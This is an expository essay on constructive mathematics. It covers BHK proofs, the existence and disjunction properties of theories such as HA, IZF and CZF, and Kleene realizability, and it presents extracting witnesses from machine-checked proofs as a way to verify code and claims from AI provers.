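# Extracting witnesses from constructive proofs to check AI-generated code and claims

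## What is a witness, and how can a proof contain one?

A constructive proof shows that something exists and gives a way to find it. The idea grew out of an early twentieth-century dispute over the foundations of mathematics. Computer scientists later took it up because a way of finding something, written precisely enough, is a program. It may also be useful now that AI systems write more proofs and code than anyone can read line by line. If a proof contains an object, a person can take the object out and test it without relying on whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

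An existence claim is a statement of the form "there is an x with property A", which logicians write ∃x A(x). An example is "there is a prime number greater than 1,000". A witness for an existence claim is a specific object t for which A(t) holds, such as 1,009 in this example. Anyone can check that 1,009 is prime by dividing it by every whole number from 2 to 31 and finding a remainder each time, regardless of who suggested the number or why.

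Some proofs of existence claims supply a witness and some do not. The difference can be hard to see on a first reading.

### Two proofs about irrational powers

A number is rational if it is a ratio of two whole numbers, as 3/4 is, and irrational otherwise, as √2 is. The standard example in the subject is the claim that there are irrational numbers a and b for which a^b is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives the usual short proof. The number √2^√2 is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, the claim holds with a = b = √2. If it is irrational, the claim holds with a = √2^√2 and b = √2, because a^b = (√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2.

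The argument is correct, but it does not identify the pair, because it shows only that one of two candidates works. The problem is the step "either it is rational or it is irrational", which is an instance of the law of excluded middle, the principle that for every statement P, either P or its negation holds. The proof uses this principle to split into two cases without establishing which one holds.

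A second proof gives a specific pair. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* takes a = √2 and b = log₂9, the power to which 2 must be raised to give 9 (about 3.17). Since √2 is 2^(1/2), a^b is the square root of 2^(log₂9), which is the square root of 9, or 3. To show that log₂9 is irrational, suppose it were m/n for positive whole numbers m and n. Then 2^m would equal 9^n, which is impossible because 2^m is even and 9^n is odd. So (√2, log₂9) is a witness that can be checked with school algebra.

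A separate and much harder theorem supplies the fact missing from the first proof. In 1930, Rodion Kuzmin proved that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Every transcendental number is irrational, so 2^√2 is irrational. It is also the square of √2^√2. If √2^√2 were rational, its square would be too, so √2^√2 is irrational and the second candidate pair is the right one. This could not have been derived from the short proof alone.

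Sometimes nobody knows the missing fact. *An introduction to Kleene realizability* (Miquel, 2021) gives an example with "or" in place of "there is": at least one of e + π and eπ is transcendental. The numbers e and π are the two solutions of X² − (e + π)X + eπ = 0. If neither e + π nor eπ were transcendental, all the coefficients would be algebraic (that is, not transcendental), so e and π would be algebraic too, which they are not. This proof does not show which of the two numbers is transcendental, and that was still an open problem when Miquel lectured on it.

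A classical proof uses excluded middle, proof by contradiction of a positive claim, or the axiom of choice, which lets one pick an element from each of a collection of non-empty sets without giving a rule for picking. A constructive proof uses none of these. Whether the axiom of choice belongs on this list depends on the setting. Miquel points out that the set-theoretic version implies excluded middle. But in *Constructive Mathematics and Computer Programming*, Martin-Löf proves a version of the axiom inside a constructive theory and attributes the uncomputable functions of classical mathematics to excluded middle and proof by contradiction, not to the axiom.

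Constructive mathematicians accept some proofs by contradiction, though they are often thought to reject them all. The usual proof that √2 is irrational assumes that √2 is rational and derives a contradiction. This is constructive because "√2 is not rational" means that assuming √2 is rational leads to a contradiction. Constructive mathematicians do reject an argument that assumes no x has property A, derives a contradiction, and concludes that some x has A, because the contradiction shows that the assumption was wrong but does not produce an x.

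David Hilbert made arguments of the second kind famous in 1890, with a proof that certain infinite families of algebraic expressions have a finite set of generators. He showed that the absence of such a set would lead to a contradiction, but he did not produce the set. Paul Gordan, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, replied that this was theology and not mathematics. Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's, later wrote that pure existence proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location". Mathematicians accepted Hilbert's method anyway, and most of them use it routinely today.

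### What a constructive proof consists of

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer led the opposition to such methods. Brouwer's student Arend Heyting and the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov turned the objection into an account of what a proof of each kind of statement has to consist of, and the account now carries all three names: the Brouwer-Heyting-Kolmogorov reading, or BHK for short. The credit is a little untidy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Intuitionistic Logic* follows historians who trace the clauses to an explanation that Heyting gave in 1934. nLab's *BHK interpretation* finds the idea already in Kolmogorov in 1932, sees the first recognisable statement by Heyting only in 1956, and adds that Brouwer never formulated anything of the sort. Nobody disputes the clauses themselves:

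| Statement | What a proof of it consists of |
|---|---|
| There is an x with A(x) | an object t, together with a proof of A(t) |
| A or B | a choice of one side, together with a proof of that side |
| A and B | a proof of A and a proof of B |
| A implies B | a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| not A | a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of 0 = 1 |
| For every x, A(x) | a method that, given any x, produces a proof of A(x) |

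On the reading in the first row, a proof contains a witness as one of its two halves. Here the witness is the pair (√2, log₂9), and the other half is the algebra that gives 3, together with the argument about odd and even numbers.

The statement "if n is even, then n² is even" illustrates the clause for "implies". "n is even" means that there is a k with n = 2k, so a proof of it provides such a k. The method has to turn this k into a witness that n² is even. Since n² = 4k² = 2 × 2k², it returns 2k². Given 3 as the witness that 6 is even, it returns 18 as the witness that 36 is even.

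Under BHK, a proof of excluded middle, "for every statement P, P or not P", would be a method that takes any statement and returns a proof or a refutation of it. No one has such a method, though particular instances often have constructive proofs. "Every whole number is zero or not zero" has an easy one, since we can check whether a given whole number is zero. The same statement about real numbers does not, because a computer handles a real number only through finite approximations, and an approximation that reads 0.000 to a million places leaves open whether a nonzero digit appears later. A constructive mathematician claims more with "or" and "there is" than a classical one does.

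The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that "every constructive proof contains, in principle, an algorithm". The qualifier "in principle" matters because BHK is informal. *A categorical reading of the numerical existence property in constructive foundations* observes that BHK leaves open what counts as a proof of an atomic statement, one with no logical words in it, such as an equation. BHK also doesn't define "method", and it describes only what constructive proofs ought to be like. A formal theory has the existence property if it provides a witness for each existence claim it proves, and whether a given theory has this property is a mathematical question about that theory.

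### A correct program is a witness too

So far the witnesses have been numbers, but a program can also be one. Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, begin with specifications, which are formal statements of what a program must achieve, but not how. In one of their examples, the integer square root, the input is a whole number n ≥ 0 and the output is a whole number z such that z² ≤ n < (z + 1)². For n = 10 the output must be 3, since 9 ≤ 10 < 16.

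The condition on the input is the precondition and the condition on the output is the postcondition. Saying that some program can meet the specification means that for every input x that satisfies the precondition, there is an output y that satisfies the postcondition. Manna and Waldinger propose to prove this theorem constructively and extract the program from the proof. In another of their examples, the program must return the last element of a list. They use the precondition to restrict the input to non-empty lists, because an empty list has no last element and the theorem would be false if it were allowed.

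The square root is simple enough to do in full. The proof goes by induction on n, which means proving the claim for 0 and then showing how to pass from any n to n + 1. For n = 0, take z = 0, since 0 ≤ 0 < 1. Now suppose that z works for n. Compare (z + 1)² with n + 1. If (z + 1)² ≤ n + 1, take z + 1 as the new root. It is not too small, because n < (z + 1)² gives n + 1 ≤ (z + 1)² < (z + 2)². If instead (z + 1)² > n + 1, keep z, which still satisfies z² ≤ n + 1. The proof contains this program:

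```
root(0)     = 0
root(n + 1) = z + 1   if (z + 1)² ≤ n + 1
              z       otherwise
              where z = root(n)
```

Each part of the program comes from a part of the proof. The induction became the recursion, the case split became the "if", and the objects named in each case became the return values. The case split causes no problem because a machine can finish comparing two whole numbers. If the proof had split on an undecided question, as the short proof about √2^√2 does, the program would contain an "if" that nobody could evaluate. Martin-Löf gives this as the reason for avoiding excluded middle that a programmer can see at once.

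Different proofs of one theorem establish its truth equally well but contain different programs. The proof above goes from 0 to n one step at a time, so its program takes a million steps to find the root of a million. Another proof uses the fact that if z is the root of n/4, rounded down, then the root of n is either 2z or 2z + 1. Its program finds the root of a million in ten steps.

The program can be derived during the proof. Manna and Waldinger keep their proofs in a table with columns for assertions, goals and outputs. At the start, the goal is the postcondition and the output is the unknown z. When a deduction substitutes a term for z in the goal, it makes the same substitution in the output. In one of their illustrations, the goal is that two numbers both divide z, and the output is z + 1. The rule that every non-zero integer divides 0 lets them replace z with 0, so the output becomes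 0 + 1. Once the goal has been reduced to "true" and the output contains only instructions of the programming language, the output is the program. In 1978 this design had not been implemented.

Martin-Löf goes further and treats proving and programming as the same activity. In the paper's formal language, a ∈ A can mean that a is an element of the set A, a proof of the proposition A, or a program for the task A. Someone who writes a proof in this language has therefore also written a program.

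### Letting an untrusted author write the proof

Proofs in ordinary constructive mathematics are written in prose, which leaves their programs implicit. Martin-Löf notes that making these programs fit for a machine takes considerable work. Writing the proofs in a formal language removes that obstacle and also lets a machine check the proofs.

The software for this is a proof assistant, a program in which people write formal proofs and have them checked. *Two Lectures on Constructive Type Theory* lists Agda, Coq (since renamed Rocq) and Nuprl as assistants for constructive theories. Lean, another assistant, is now used heavily in work on AI, though much of the mathematics written in it relies on classical axioms, which are statements the system accepts without proof. The finished proof is a proof term, a formal object that spells out every step. A small program inside the assistant, called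 the kernel, checks the proof term and accepts or rejects it. The rest of the assistant may be large and include many tools for finding proofs, but errors there do little harm as long as the kernel checks the result.

Schwichtenberg (2016) remarks in *Decorating natural deduction* that proofs, unlike programs, are easy to check for correctness. A proof includes the reason for each step, while a program alone gives a checker little information. In *Code Carrying Proofs*, Schwichtenberg concludes that a program's correctness is not in question when the program comes out of a machine-checkable proof. Correctness here means agreement with the specification. The claim is still strong, and it includes no condition on who wrote the proof.

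That omission makes the idea attractive for AI. A learned prover is an AI system trained to write formal proofs, usually with a reward each time the checker accepts one. Its reasoning may be opaque and its reliability unknown. Under the proposal examined here, a person writes the specification and the learned prover writes a proof that something satisfies it. The kernel checks the proof. An extraction program then translates the proof into a program that computes the witness. The person also checks the witness, by running it or testing it against the specification. The kernel should reject a bad proof, and if a bad witness still got through, the person's test could catch it.

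We don't need to trust the learned prover, only the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the check to be valid. It has four parts: the statement the person wrote, the axioms the proof uses, the checker that accepted the proof, and the extraction that turned the proof into a witness.

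## What do the existence and disjunction properties guarantee?

Logicians distinguish several properties that describe whether a theory's proofs yield their witnesses. Rathjen's *Metamathematical Properties of Intuitionistic Set Theories with Choice Principles* lists nine, four of which matter here. In the table, T is the theory and T ⊢ S means that T proves S. In the middle column, the statements that T proves must be closed, meaning they have no free variables. For example, "3 is prime" is closed, but "x is prime" is not because x is free.

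| Property | If | then |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunction property | T ⊢ A or B | T ⊢ A, or T ⊢ B |
| Existence property | T ⊢ ∃x A(x) | T ⊢ A(t) for some definite t |
| Numerical existence property | T ⊢ there is a natural number x with A(x) | T ⊢ A(n) for some numeral n |
| Church's rule | T ⊢ for every natural number x there is a natural number y with A(x, y) | for some program e, T ⊢ for every natural number x, A(x, e(x)) |

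Church's rule covers the square root example, where e is the program that finds the root. The rule also requires T to prove that e halts with a correct output on every input.

Kurt Gödel observed in 1932 that intuitionistic propositional logic, the constructive logic of "and", "or", "implies" and "not", has the disjunction property. Gerhard Gentzen extended the result to "for every" and "there is" in work published in 1934 and 1935. In 1945, Stephen Kleene proved both properties for a theory of arithmetic called Heyting arithmetic, or HA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic* lists HA's axioms: equations for addition, multiplication and similar functions, basic facts about 0 and "the next number", and induction. Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard classical theory, has the same axioms about numbers and adds excluded middle to the logic.

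### Why a proof in pure logic displays its witness

Gentzen's rules are either introduction rules, which build a statement, or elimination rules, which use a statement we already have. For example, the introduction rule for ∃ lets us infer ∃x A(x) from A(t). The elimination rule for ∃ lets us start from ∃x A(x), pick a fresh name b, assume A(b) and nothing else about b, and derive a conclusion C that does not mention b. We may then assert C without assuming A(b).

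Because of this elimination rule, a proof can conclude that an object exists without identifying one. Suppose a lemma states that some even number exceeds 10, and its proof uses 12. The main proof uses the lemma to introduce an unspecified even number b greater than 10, notes that b + 1 is odd and exceeds 10, and concludes that some odd number exceeds 10. This doesn't identify an odd number, because b is unspecified. But the proof takes a detour by introducing "there is" from 12 and then immediately eliminating it. If we replace b with 12 throughout the main argument, we no longer need the lemma, and the proof ends by inferring the existence claim from the facts that 12 + 1 is odd and exceeds 10.

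Logicians call such a detour a cut, and they call a proof without cuts normal. Any proof in intuitionistic logic becomes normal after finitely many replacements like the one above.

In a normal proof with no open assumptions, the last step must be an introduction. *The Complexity of the Disjunction and Existential Properties in Intuitionistic Logic* (Buss and Mints, 1999) argues this by contradiction. Every elimination has a main premise, the statement that it takes apart. If the last step were an elimination, we could trace a path up from the last line, going from main premise to main premise for as long as the steps are eliminations. The path must end because the proof is finite. It can't end at an assumption, because the last line doesn't depend on one and no elimination rule removes assumptions from its main premise. It can't end at an introduction either, because an introduction followed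 by an elimination of the same statement is a cut, and a normal proof has no cuts.

Only one introduction rule produces ∃x A(x), and its premise is A(t) for some term t. An introduction rule for "A or B" has either A or B as its premise. This gives both the existence and disjunction properties for pure logic.

The argument fails if excluded middle ("P or not P") is an axiom, because the path can then end at that axiom, where the "or" doesn't come from an introduction rule.

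The argument also shows why the statement has to be closed. HA proves "x = 0 or x ≠ 0" with x free, but it proves neither "x = 0" nor "x ≠ 0", since each is false for some x. The choice depends on x, and in such cases Church's rule supplies a program instead of a single answer.

### Which hypotheses do no harm

An extra hypothesis can make the disjunction and existence properties fail, just as excluded middle can. From the hypothesis "A or B" we can derive "A or B", but usually neither A nor B alone. Similarly, if we assume that something with a given property exists, we usually can't derive that any particular thing has it. Whoever supplies the hypothesis would have to supply the witness too.

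Other hypotheses are harmless. A Harrop formula, named after the logician Ronald Harrop, asserts no "or" and no "there is" of its own. Miquel gives the grammar:

- Every equation is a Harrop formula, and so are the constants "true" and "false".
- "H and K" is a Harrop formula if H and K both are.
- "For every x, H" is a Harrop formula if H is.
- "A implies H" is a Harrop formula if H is, whatever A may be.

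Every negation qualifies by the last clause, because "not A" is "A implies false". Harrop showed that if a closed hypothesis C of this kind yields "A or B", then C yields A or C yields B. Smith describes this as extending Kleene's result to derivations from assumptions. Kleene returned to the question in *Disjunction and existence under implication in elementary intuitionistic formalisms* (1962), using a method now called the slash.

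A proof may assume that no even number above 2 fails to be a sum of two primes and still yield a witness for the existence claim it reaches. If the assumption is false, the witness may be wrong, but it will still be a definite object. A proof that assumes "this program halts or it does not" is not guaranteed to yield such a witness.

### What arithmetic adds

In pure logic, the axioms of HA count as hypotheses, and nearly all of them are Harrop formulas. Induction is the exception, because the statement it proves for every number may begin with "there is", as "n has a root" did in the square root proof. But we can unroll the induction for any particular number. For example, the proof that 3 has a root becomes the proof for 0 followed by three applications of the step, and the detours can then be removed as before. Kleene's alternative, realizability, assigns a program to every theorem of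 HA.

The witness is also more definite in arithmetic. In pure logic, t can be an expression that we can't evaluate. In HA, a closed term is built only from 0, "the next number" and functions with defining equations, so we can compute it to a numeral. The existence property and the numerical existence property are therefore equivalent for HA.

The numerical property also implies the disjunction property. In HA, "A or B" is equivalent to "there is a number x such that x = 0 implies A, and x ≠ 0 implies B." If the theory proves this for a specific numeral, we can find out which of A and B it proves by checking whether the numeral is 0.

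In 1975, Harvey Friedman proved the converse for recursively enumerable extensions of HA, meaning those whose theorems some program can list. If such an extension has the disjunction property, it also has the numerical existence property. This direction is more surprising, because a choice between two statements seems to carry much less information than a number.

A self-referential formula, of the kind Gödel used for incompleteness, shows how this can be. Suppose that T proves ∃x A(x), and number all the proofs in T. We define three statements together:

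- D(x): some proof with a number z ≤ x proves Q, and no proof with a number below z proves P.
- P: there is an x with A(x) and D(x).
- Q: there is an x with A(x) and not D(x).

The definitions are circular, but Gödel's technique makes them legitimate. For a given x, checking finitely many proofs settles whether D(x) holds, so T proves "D(x) or not D(x)". Since T also proves ∃x A(x), it proves "P or Q". By the disjunction property, it proves P or it proves Q. Let p be the number of the first proof of either.

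If that proof proves Q, then D(x) holds for every x ≥ p, and T proves this. By Q, A(x) holds for some x where D(x) fails, so that x must be smaller than p. T therefore proves "A(0) or A(1) or … or A(p − 1)", and applying the disjunction property repeatedly gives a specific n for which T proves A(n).

If the first proof is instead a proof of P, then D(x) never holds, because any proof of Q comes after it. T also proves this, so it refutes P. T is therefore inconsistent and proves everything, including A(0).

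The argument needs T to verify which numbers stand for its own proofs, which is why T must be recursively enumerable. Friedman (1977), in *On the derivability of instantiation properties*, notes that this requirement is essential. Moczydlowski (2005), in *A question on disjunction and numerical existence properties for extensions of HA*, describes a counterexample that extends HA with a false sentence and has the disjunction property but not the numerical existence property. He asks whether a true extension could do the same. The exception does not affect proof assistants, because running the kernel on every possible proof term would, in principle, list all the theorems of a proof assistant's theory.

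### How classical arithmetic fails

Let G be a closed statement that PA neither proves nor refutes. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in a version due to J. Barkley Rosser, supplies one as long as PA is consistent. Now consider this existence claim:

∃x ((x = 0 and G) or (x = 1 and not G))

PA proves it immediately from "G or not G". If PA also proved the instance for 0, which is "(0 = 0 and G) or (0 = 1 and not G)", then G would follow, because 0 = 1 is false. Likewise, the instance for 1 would give "not G", and the instance for any larger number would give a contradiction. PA proves none of these, so it proves that a witness exists without proving any instance. Miquel states the general theorem that both the disjunction property and the numerical existence property fail for every consistent classical theory that contains a little arithmetic and whose theorems a program can list.

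A correct witness still exists. If G is Gödel's own sentence, which amounts to "PA does not prove G", then G is true provided that PA is consistent, and the witness is 0. Someone who accepts that PA is consistent can therefore know that 0 is correct, although PA has no proof of this.

Church's rule fails for PA, and no outside knowledge can repair the failure. PA proves that for every program x there is a y that equals 1 if x halts and 0 if it doesn't, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can compute this y for every x.

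HA avoids these failures by proving fewer statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about HA's own consistency. For each number x, HA proves "either some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in HA, or x does not", because checking x is a finite task. Classical logic lets us infer "either some number codes such a proof, or no number does". HA can't prove this, because by the disjunction property it would have to prove one side. A proof of the first side would produce a specific number coding a proof of 0 = 1, and there is none. The second side states that HA is consistent, which HA can't prove by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

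Omitting excluded middle from the logic doesn't guarantee the existence and disjunction properties, because a seemingly harmless axiom can imply excluded middle. One of Miquel's examples is the axiom that every non-empty set of natural numbers has a least member. For any statement P, let S be the set that contains 1, and also contains 0 if P holds. S is not empty, so by the axiom it has a least member. If that member is 0, P holds. If it is 1, then 0 is not in S, so P fails. This proves "P or not P" for any P. Each constructive theory therefore needs its own proof that it has both properties, and they must be checked again whenever an axiom is added.

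### Set theories

Most mathematics needs more than arithmetic, and two set theories are standard constructive foundations for it. Intuitionistic Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (IZF) uses intuitionistic logic and keeps the usual axioms of set theory as far as possible, rewording those that would imply excluded middle. Constructive Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (CZF) is more restrictive. It has no axiom that collects all the subsets of a set, and it limits Separation, the axiom that forms the set of all members of a given set with some property. In CZF, that property may refer only to members of given sets, not to the whole universe of sets.

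Both theories have the disjunction and numerical existence properties. Michael Beeson proved this for IZF, and Rathjen (2005), in *The disjunction and related properties for constructive Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory*, proved it for CZF, along with Church's rule. Rathjen later showed that the properties still hold after adding weak forms of the axiom of choice, such as countable choice, which allows one choice for each natural number. These later results include an explicit method for building the program of Church's rule from the proof.

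The language of set theory has no numerals or other names for particular sets, so for claims about sets in general, the existence property requires a witness that the theory can define. Whenever T proves ∃x A(x), there must be a formula D(x) such that T proves that exactly one x satisfies D and that this x satisfies A.

Whether IZF has the existence property depends on how one of its axioms is worded. Suppose that every x in a set a is related to some y. Under the axiom of Replacement, if each x has exactly one such y, then these y's form a set. The axiom of Collection also applies when an x has more than one such y. Under Collection, there is a set containing at least one y for each x, but the axiom does not identify that set. John Myhill proved that IZF with Replacement has the existence property, and Friedman and Andre Ščedrov proved that IZF with Collection does not.

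Rathjen (2020), in *The Existence Property among Set Theories*, gives the statement on which the existence property fails for IZF. The statement uses the usual formula for "z is an uncountable cardinal" (an infinite size larger than that of the natural numbers), with each basic part D replaced by "D, or excluded middle holds for set membership". IZF proves that there is a set y such that, if anything satisfies the changed formula, then some member of y does. But no definition picks out a set that IZF can prove to be such a y.

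Rathjen conjectured that CZF lacks the property too, and Andrew Swan proved it. Rathjen (2012), in *From the weak to the strong existence property*, found that Collection alone does not explain both failures. IZF with Collection lacks even a weaker property, which asks only for a definable set of witnesses instead of a single definable witness. Several other theories with Collection have this weaker property, including CZF with the power set axiom added, so Rathjen attributes its failure in IZF to the combination of Collection and unrestricted Separation. CZF without its Subset Collection axiom has the full existence property.

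Some classical theories have the existence property in this definable form, but Rathjen remarks that they have it for the wrong reason. One is classical set theory with the axiom V = L, which gives a definable ordering of all sets in which every non-empty collection has a first member. If something satisfies A, we can define a witness as the first thing that does. PA can do the same with "the least number x such that A(x)". Applied to the claim about G, this defines a number that is 0 if G holds and 1 if it doesn't. PA proves that exactly one number fits the definition, but nobody can use the definition to find out which.

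| Theory | Numerical existence property | Existence property, with a definable witness |
|---|---|---|
| HA | yes | yes |
| IZF with Replacement | yes | yes |
| IZF with Collection | yes | no |
| CZF | yes | no |
| PA | no | yes, by excluded middle |
| Classical set theory with V = L | no | yes, by excluded middle |

The numerical property, shown in the middle column, matters more for extraction because programs and finite data all have numerical codes. A theory with this property therefore yields a usable witness whenever the claim is about such objects. The failures for IZF and CZF concern sets that no computer could hold.

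### What a theory can prove about itself

HA cannot prove its own existence property. Suppose it could, and add to HA the axiom that HA is consistent. The larger theory could then prove that HA never wrongly proves that a program halts. If HA did, it would also prove that the program halts at some specific step, which HA could refute by calculation, contradicting the added axiom. In particular, the larger theory could prove that HA does not prove its own inconsistency, which amounts to proving that the larger theory is consistent. Since the larger theory is in fact consistent, Gödel's second theorem says that it cannot prove this.

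Second-order intuitionistic arithmetic extends HA with variables for sets of numbers. It has the set existence property, which means that whenever it proves that a set of some kind exists, there is a definable set of that kind. Friedman showed that the theory can prove that it has this property.

These limits matter little to someone checking one proof. If normalization turns a proof of ∃x A(x) into a proof of A(7), the kernel can check the new proof directly. The existence property gave a reason to expect that proof, but the check does not depend on the property.

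### How large and how useful the witness is

The existence property does not limit how long it takes to find the witness or how large the witness can be. Buss and Mints measured both for pure logic. In propositional logic, an algorithm turns a proof of "A or B" into a proof of A or a proof of B in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the proof's length.

Quantifiers change this drastically. Buss and Mints construct a series of theorems about powers of 2. The m-th theorem states that, if certain basic rules of arithmetic hold, there are numbers y₁, y₂, …, yₘ where y₁ is 2⁰ and each later number is 2 raised to the one before. The sequence begins 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and the sixth number already has 19,729 digits. The length of the proofs grows only polynomially in m. But witnesses can be written only with 0, "the next number" and addition, so the term for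 yₘ needs at least as many symbols as the value of yₘ₋₁. For m = 7, that is far more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. A better extraction method can't help, because every correct witness is that long.

If we have the proof, we can bound normalization time by a tower of powers of 2 whose height is proportional to the proof's length. We can't compute a bound from the theorem alone. If we could, we would know how long to wait for any program that halts, and we could solve Turing's halting problem.

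The existence property also places no condition on the witness beyond A. A proof that some prime exceeds 1,000 may yield 1,009 or a prime with a million digits. If a person wants a sorted copy of a list but specifies only that the output must be sorted, the empty list is a valid witness.

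## How does realizability turn a proof into a program?

In realizability, a realizer is a number or program that carries the computational content of a statement, such as the witness for a "there is" or which side of an "or" holds. Stephen Kleene introduced the idea in 1945 in *On the interpretation of intuitionistic number theory*. It gives a mechanical way to compute witnesses from proofs in Heyting arithmetic (HA).

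Hilbert and Paul Bernays remarked that the statement "a number with property P exists" is incomplete, because it leaves out the number or the method for finding it. Kleene started from this remark and asked whether we could read every constructive statement, apart from the simplest, as incomplete in the same way. A realizer is the missing information. According to van Oosten (2000), in *Realizability*, Kleene did not set out to formalize the BHK reading, though people often assume he did because the clauses below look so much like it. He did try a clause for "implies" based on Heyting's explanation of proofs, but it didn't work.

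### Kleene's clauses

Kleene's realizers are natural numbers, so pairs and programs need numerical codes. For pairs, we can use the formula ⟨m, n⟩ = 2^m × (2n + 1) − 1, which gives every pair its own number. For example, ⟨2, 1⟩ = 4 × 3 − 1 = 11. To decode 11, we add 1 to get 12 and write it as 2² × 3. The exponent gives m = 2, and solving 2n + 1 = 3 gives n = 1. For programs, we list all those in some programming language and let the number e stand for the e-th one. We write e(m) for its output on input m, if it halts.

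| Statement | The number e realizes it if |
|---|---|
| s = t | the equation is true and e = 0 |
| A and B | e = ⟨a, b⟩, where a realizes A and b realizes B |
| A or B | e = ⟨0, a⟩, where a realizes A, or e = ⟨1, b⟩, where b realizes B |
| A implies B | for every a that realizes A, program e halts on a and e(a) realizes B |
| For every x, A(x) | for every number n, program e halts on n and e(n) realizes A(n) |
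| There is an x with A(x) | e = ⟨n, a⟩, where a realizes A(n) |

The number 0 realizes 2 + 2 = 4, and nothing realizes 2 + 2 = 5. The pair ⟨3, 0⟩ realizes "there is a k with 6 = 2k", since 3 is the witness and 0 realizes 6 = 2 × 3. A program that turns ⟨k, 0⟩ into ⟨2k², 0⟩ realizes "if 6 is even, then 36 is even". A realizer of an "or" statement begins with a 0 or 1 that shows which side holds.

The negation "not A" means "A implies 0 = 1", and nothing realizes 0 = 1. If A has a realizer, no program can turn it into a realizer of 0 = 1, so "not A" has no realizer. If A has no realizer, there are no inputs on which a program could fail, so every number realizes "not A".

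These clauses settle two points that BHK left open by making a "method" a program and testing an equation by whether it is true. They also require less than BHK does, since a realizer of A need not contain a proof of A. Troelstra, in *Realizability*, describes realizers as keeping only the numerical information, meaning the witnesses and which side of each disjunction holds.

### From the rules of proof to the parts of a program

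The soundness theorem states that every closed theorem of HA has a realizer, and its proof shows how to compute one from any proof of the theorem. Miquel writes the realizers as short functional programs instead of code numbers, which makes the translation much easier to follow. Each hypothesis becomes an input, and each step of the proof adds a piece to the program:

| Step in the proof | Piece of the program |
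|---|---|
| Use a hypothesis | read the input that holds its realizer |
| Prove "A and B" from A and from B | pair the two realizers |
| Prove "A or B" from one side | pair the tag with that side's realizer |
| Argue by cases from "A or B" | an "if" that tests the tag |
| Prove "A implies B" by assuming A | a function whose input is a realizer of A |
| Apply "A implies B" to A | call that function |
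| Prove "for every x, A(x)" | a function whose input is x |
| Apply "for every x, A(x)" to a term t | call that function on the value of t |
| Prove "there is an x with A(x)" from A(t) | pair the value of t with the realizer of A(t) |
| Use "there is an x with A(x)" | take the pair apart and continue |
| Replace equals with equals | nothing |

The axioms need realizers too. A program that always outputs 0 realizes the equations that define addition and multiplication. Any number realizes the axiom that no number has 0 as its successor, because the axiom negates an equation that never has a realizer.

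Induction becomes recursion, as it did in the square root program. Suppose b realizes A(0), and s realizes "for every x, A(x) implies A(x + 1)". Define r(0) = b, and let r(x + 1) be the result of applying s to x and r(x). Then r(0) realizes A(0), and whenever r(x) realizes A(x), r(x + 1) realizes A(x + 1). So r realizes "for every x, A(x)".

### Even or odd, worked in full

Take the claim that for every x there is a y with x = 2y or x = 2y + 1. The proof is by induction on x.

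For x = 0, y = 0 makes the left equation true, so the realizer is ⟨0, ⟨0, 0⟩⟩. The first 0 is the witness, the second is the tag for "even", and the third realizes the equation 0 = 2 × 0.

For the induction step, suppose y works for x. If x = 2y, then x + 1 = 2y + 1, so the same y works for x + 1, with the right-hand equation. If x = 2y + 1, then x + 1 = 2y + 2 = 2(y + 1), so y + 1 works, with the left-hand equation.

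The step assumes the claim for x, so it becomes a function whose inputs are x and a realizer of that claim. To use the claim, the function takes the realizer apart, which gives it y and a tag. The two cases of the proof become two cases of the function, one for each tag:

```
step(x, ⟨y, ⟨0, 0⟩⟩) = ⟨y,     ⟨1, 0⟩⟩
step(x, ⟨y, ⟨1, 0⟩⟩) = ⟨y + 1, ⟨0, 0⟩⟩

half(0)     = ⟨0, ⟨0, 0⟩⟩
half(x + 1) = step(x, half(x))
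```

The algebra in the step has disappeared, because replacing equals with equals adds nothing to the program. Running half on 5 gives these values along the way:

| x | half(x) | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⟨0, ⟨0, 0⟩⟩ | 0 = 2 × 0 |
| 1 | ⟨0, ⟨1, 0⟩⟩ | 1 = 2 × 0 + 1 |
| 2 | ⟨1, ⟨0, 0⟩⟩ | 2 = 2 × 1 |
| 3 | ⟨1, ⟨1, 0⟩⟩ | 3 = 2 × 1 + 1 |
| 4 | ⟨2, ⟨0, 0⟩⟩ | 4 = 2 × 2 |
| 5 | ⟨2, ⟨1, 0⟩⟩ | 5 = 2 × 2 + 1 |

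For 5, the result is the witness y = 2 with the tag 1, which means "odd". In Kleene's coding, ⟨1, 0⟩ is 1 and ⟨2, 1⟩ is 11, so the single number 11 realizes "there is a y with 5 = 2y or 5 = 2y + 1".

The program half also tests whether a number is even, although the proof was not written to produce a test. Any realizer of "for every x, A(x) or B(x)" gives such a test, because its tag indicates which of the two holds for each x. The statement "for every x, program x halts or program x does not halt" has no realizer, because the tags would solve the halting problem. By the soundness theorem, HA therefore cannot prove this statement. Classical arithmetic (PA) proves it immediately, so Kleene's method does not apply directly to classical proofs. Jean-Louis Krivine later developed a version that does.

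### Realized statements that HA cannot prove

Suppose that HA proves ∃x A(x). The soundness theorem gives a realizer ⟨n, a⟩, where a realizes A(n). This supplies a number n, but the existence property also requires that HA proves A(n).

If A(n) is an equation and has a realizer, it also has a proof in HA, because a realized equation is true and HA can prove any true equation between particular numbers by calculating both sides. When A is more complicated, A(n) may have a realizer but no proof in HA.

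Gödel's sentence, which states its own unprovability in HA, is one example of a sentence that is realizable but not provable in HA. We can write it as "for every x, f(x) = 0" for a computable function f. Since the sentence is true, a program that always outputs 0 realizes it.

Other realized statements are false by classical standards. The halting statement above has no realizer, so every number realizes its negation, "it is not the case that every program either halts or does not halt", which is a contradiction in classical logic.

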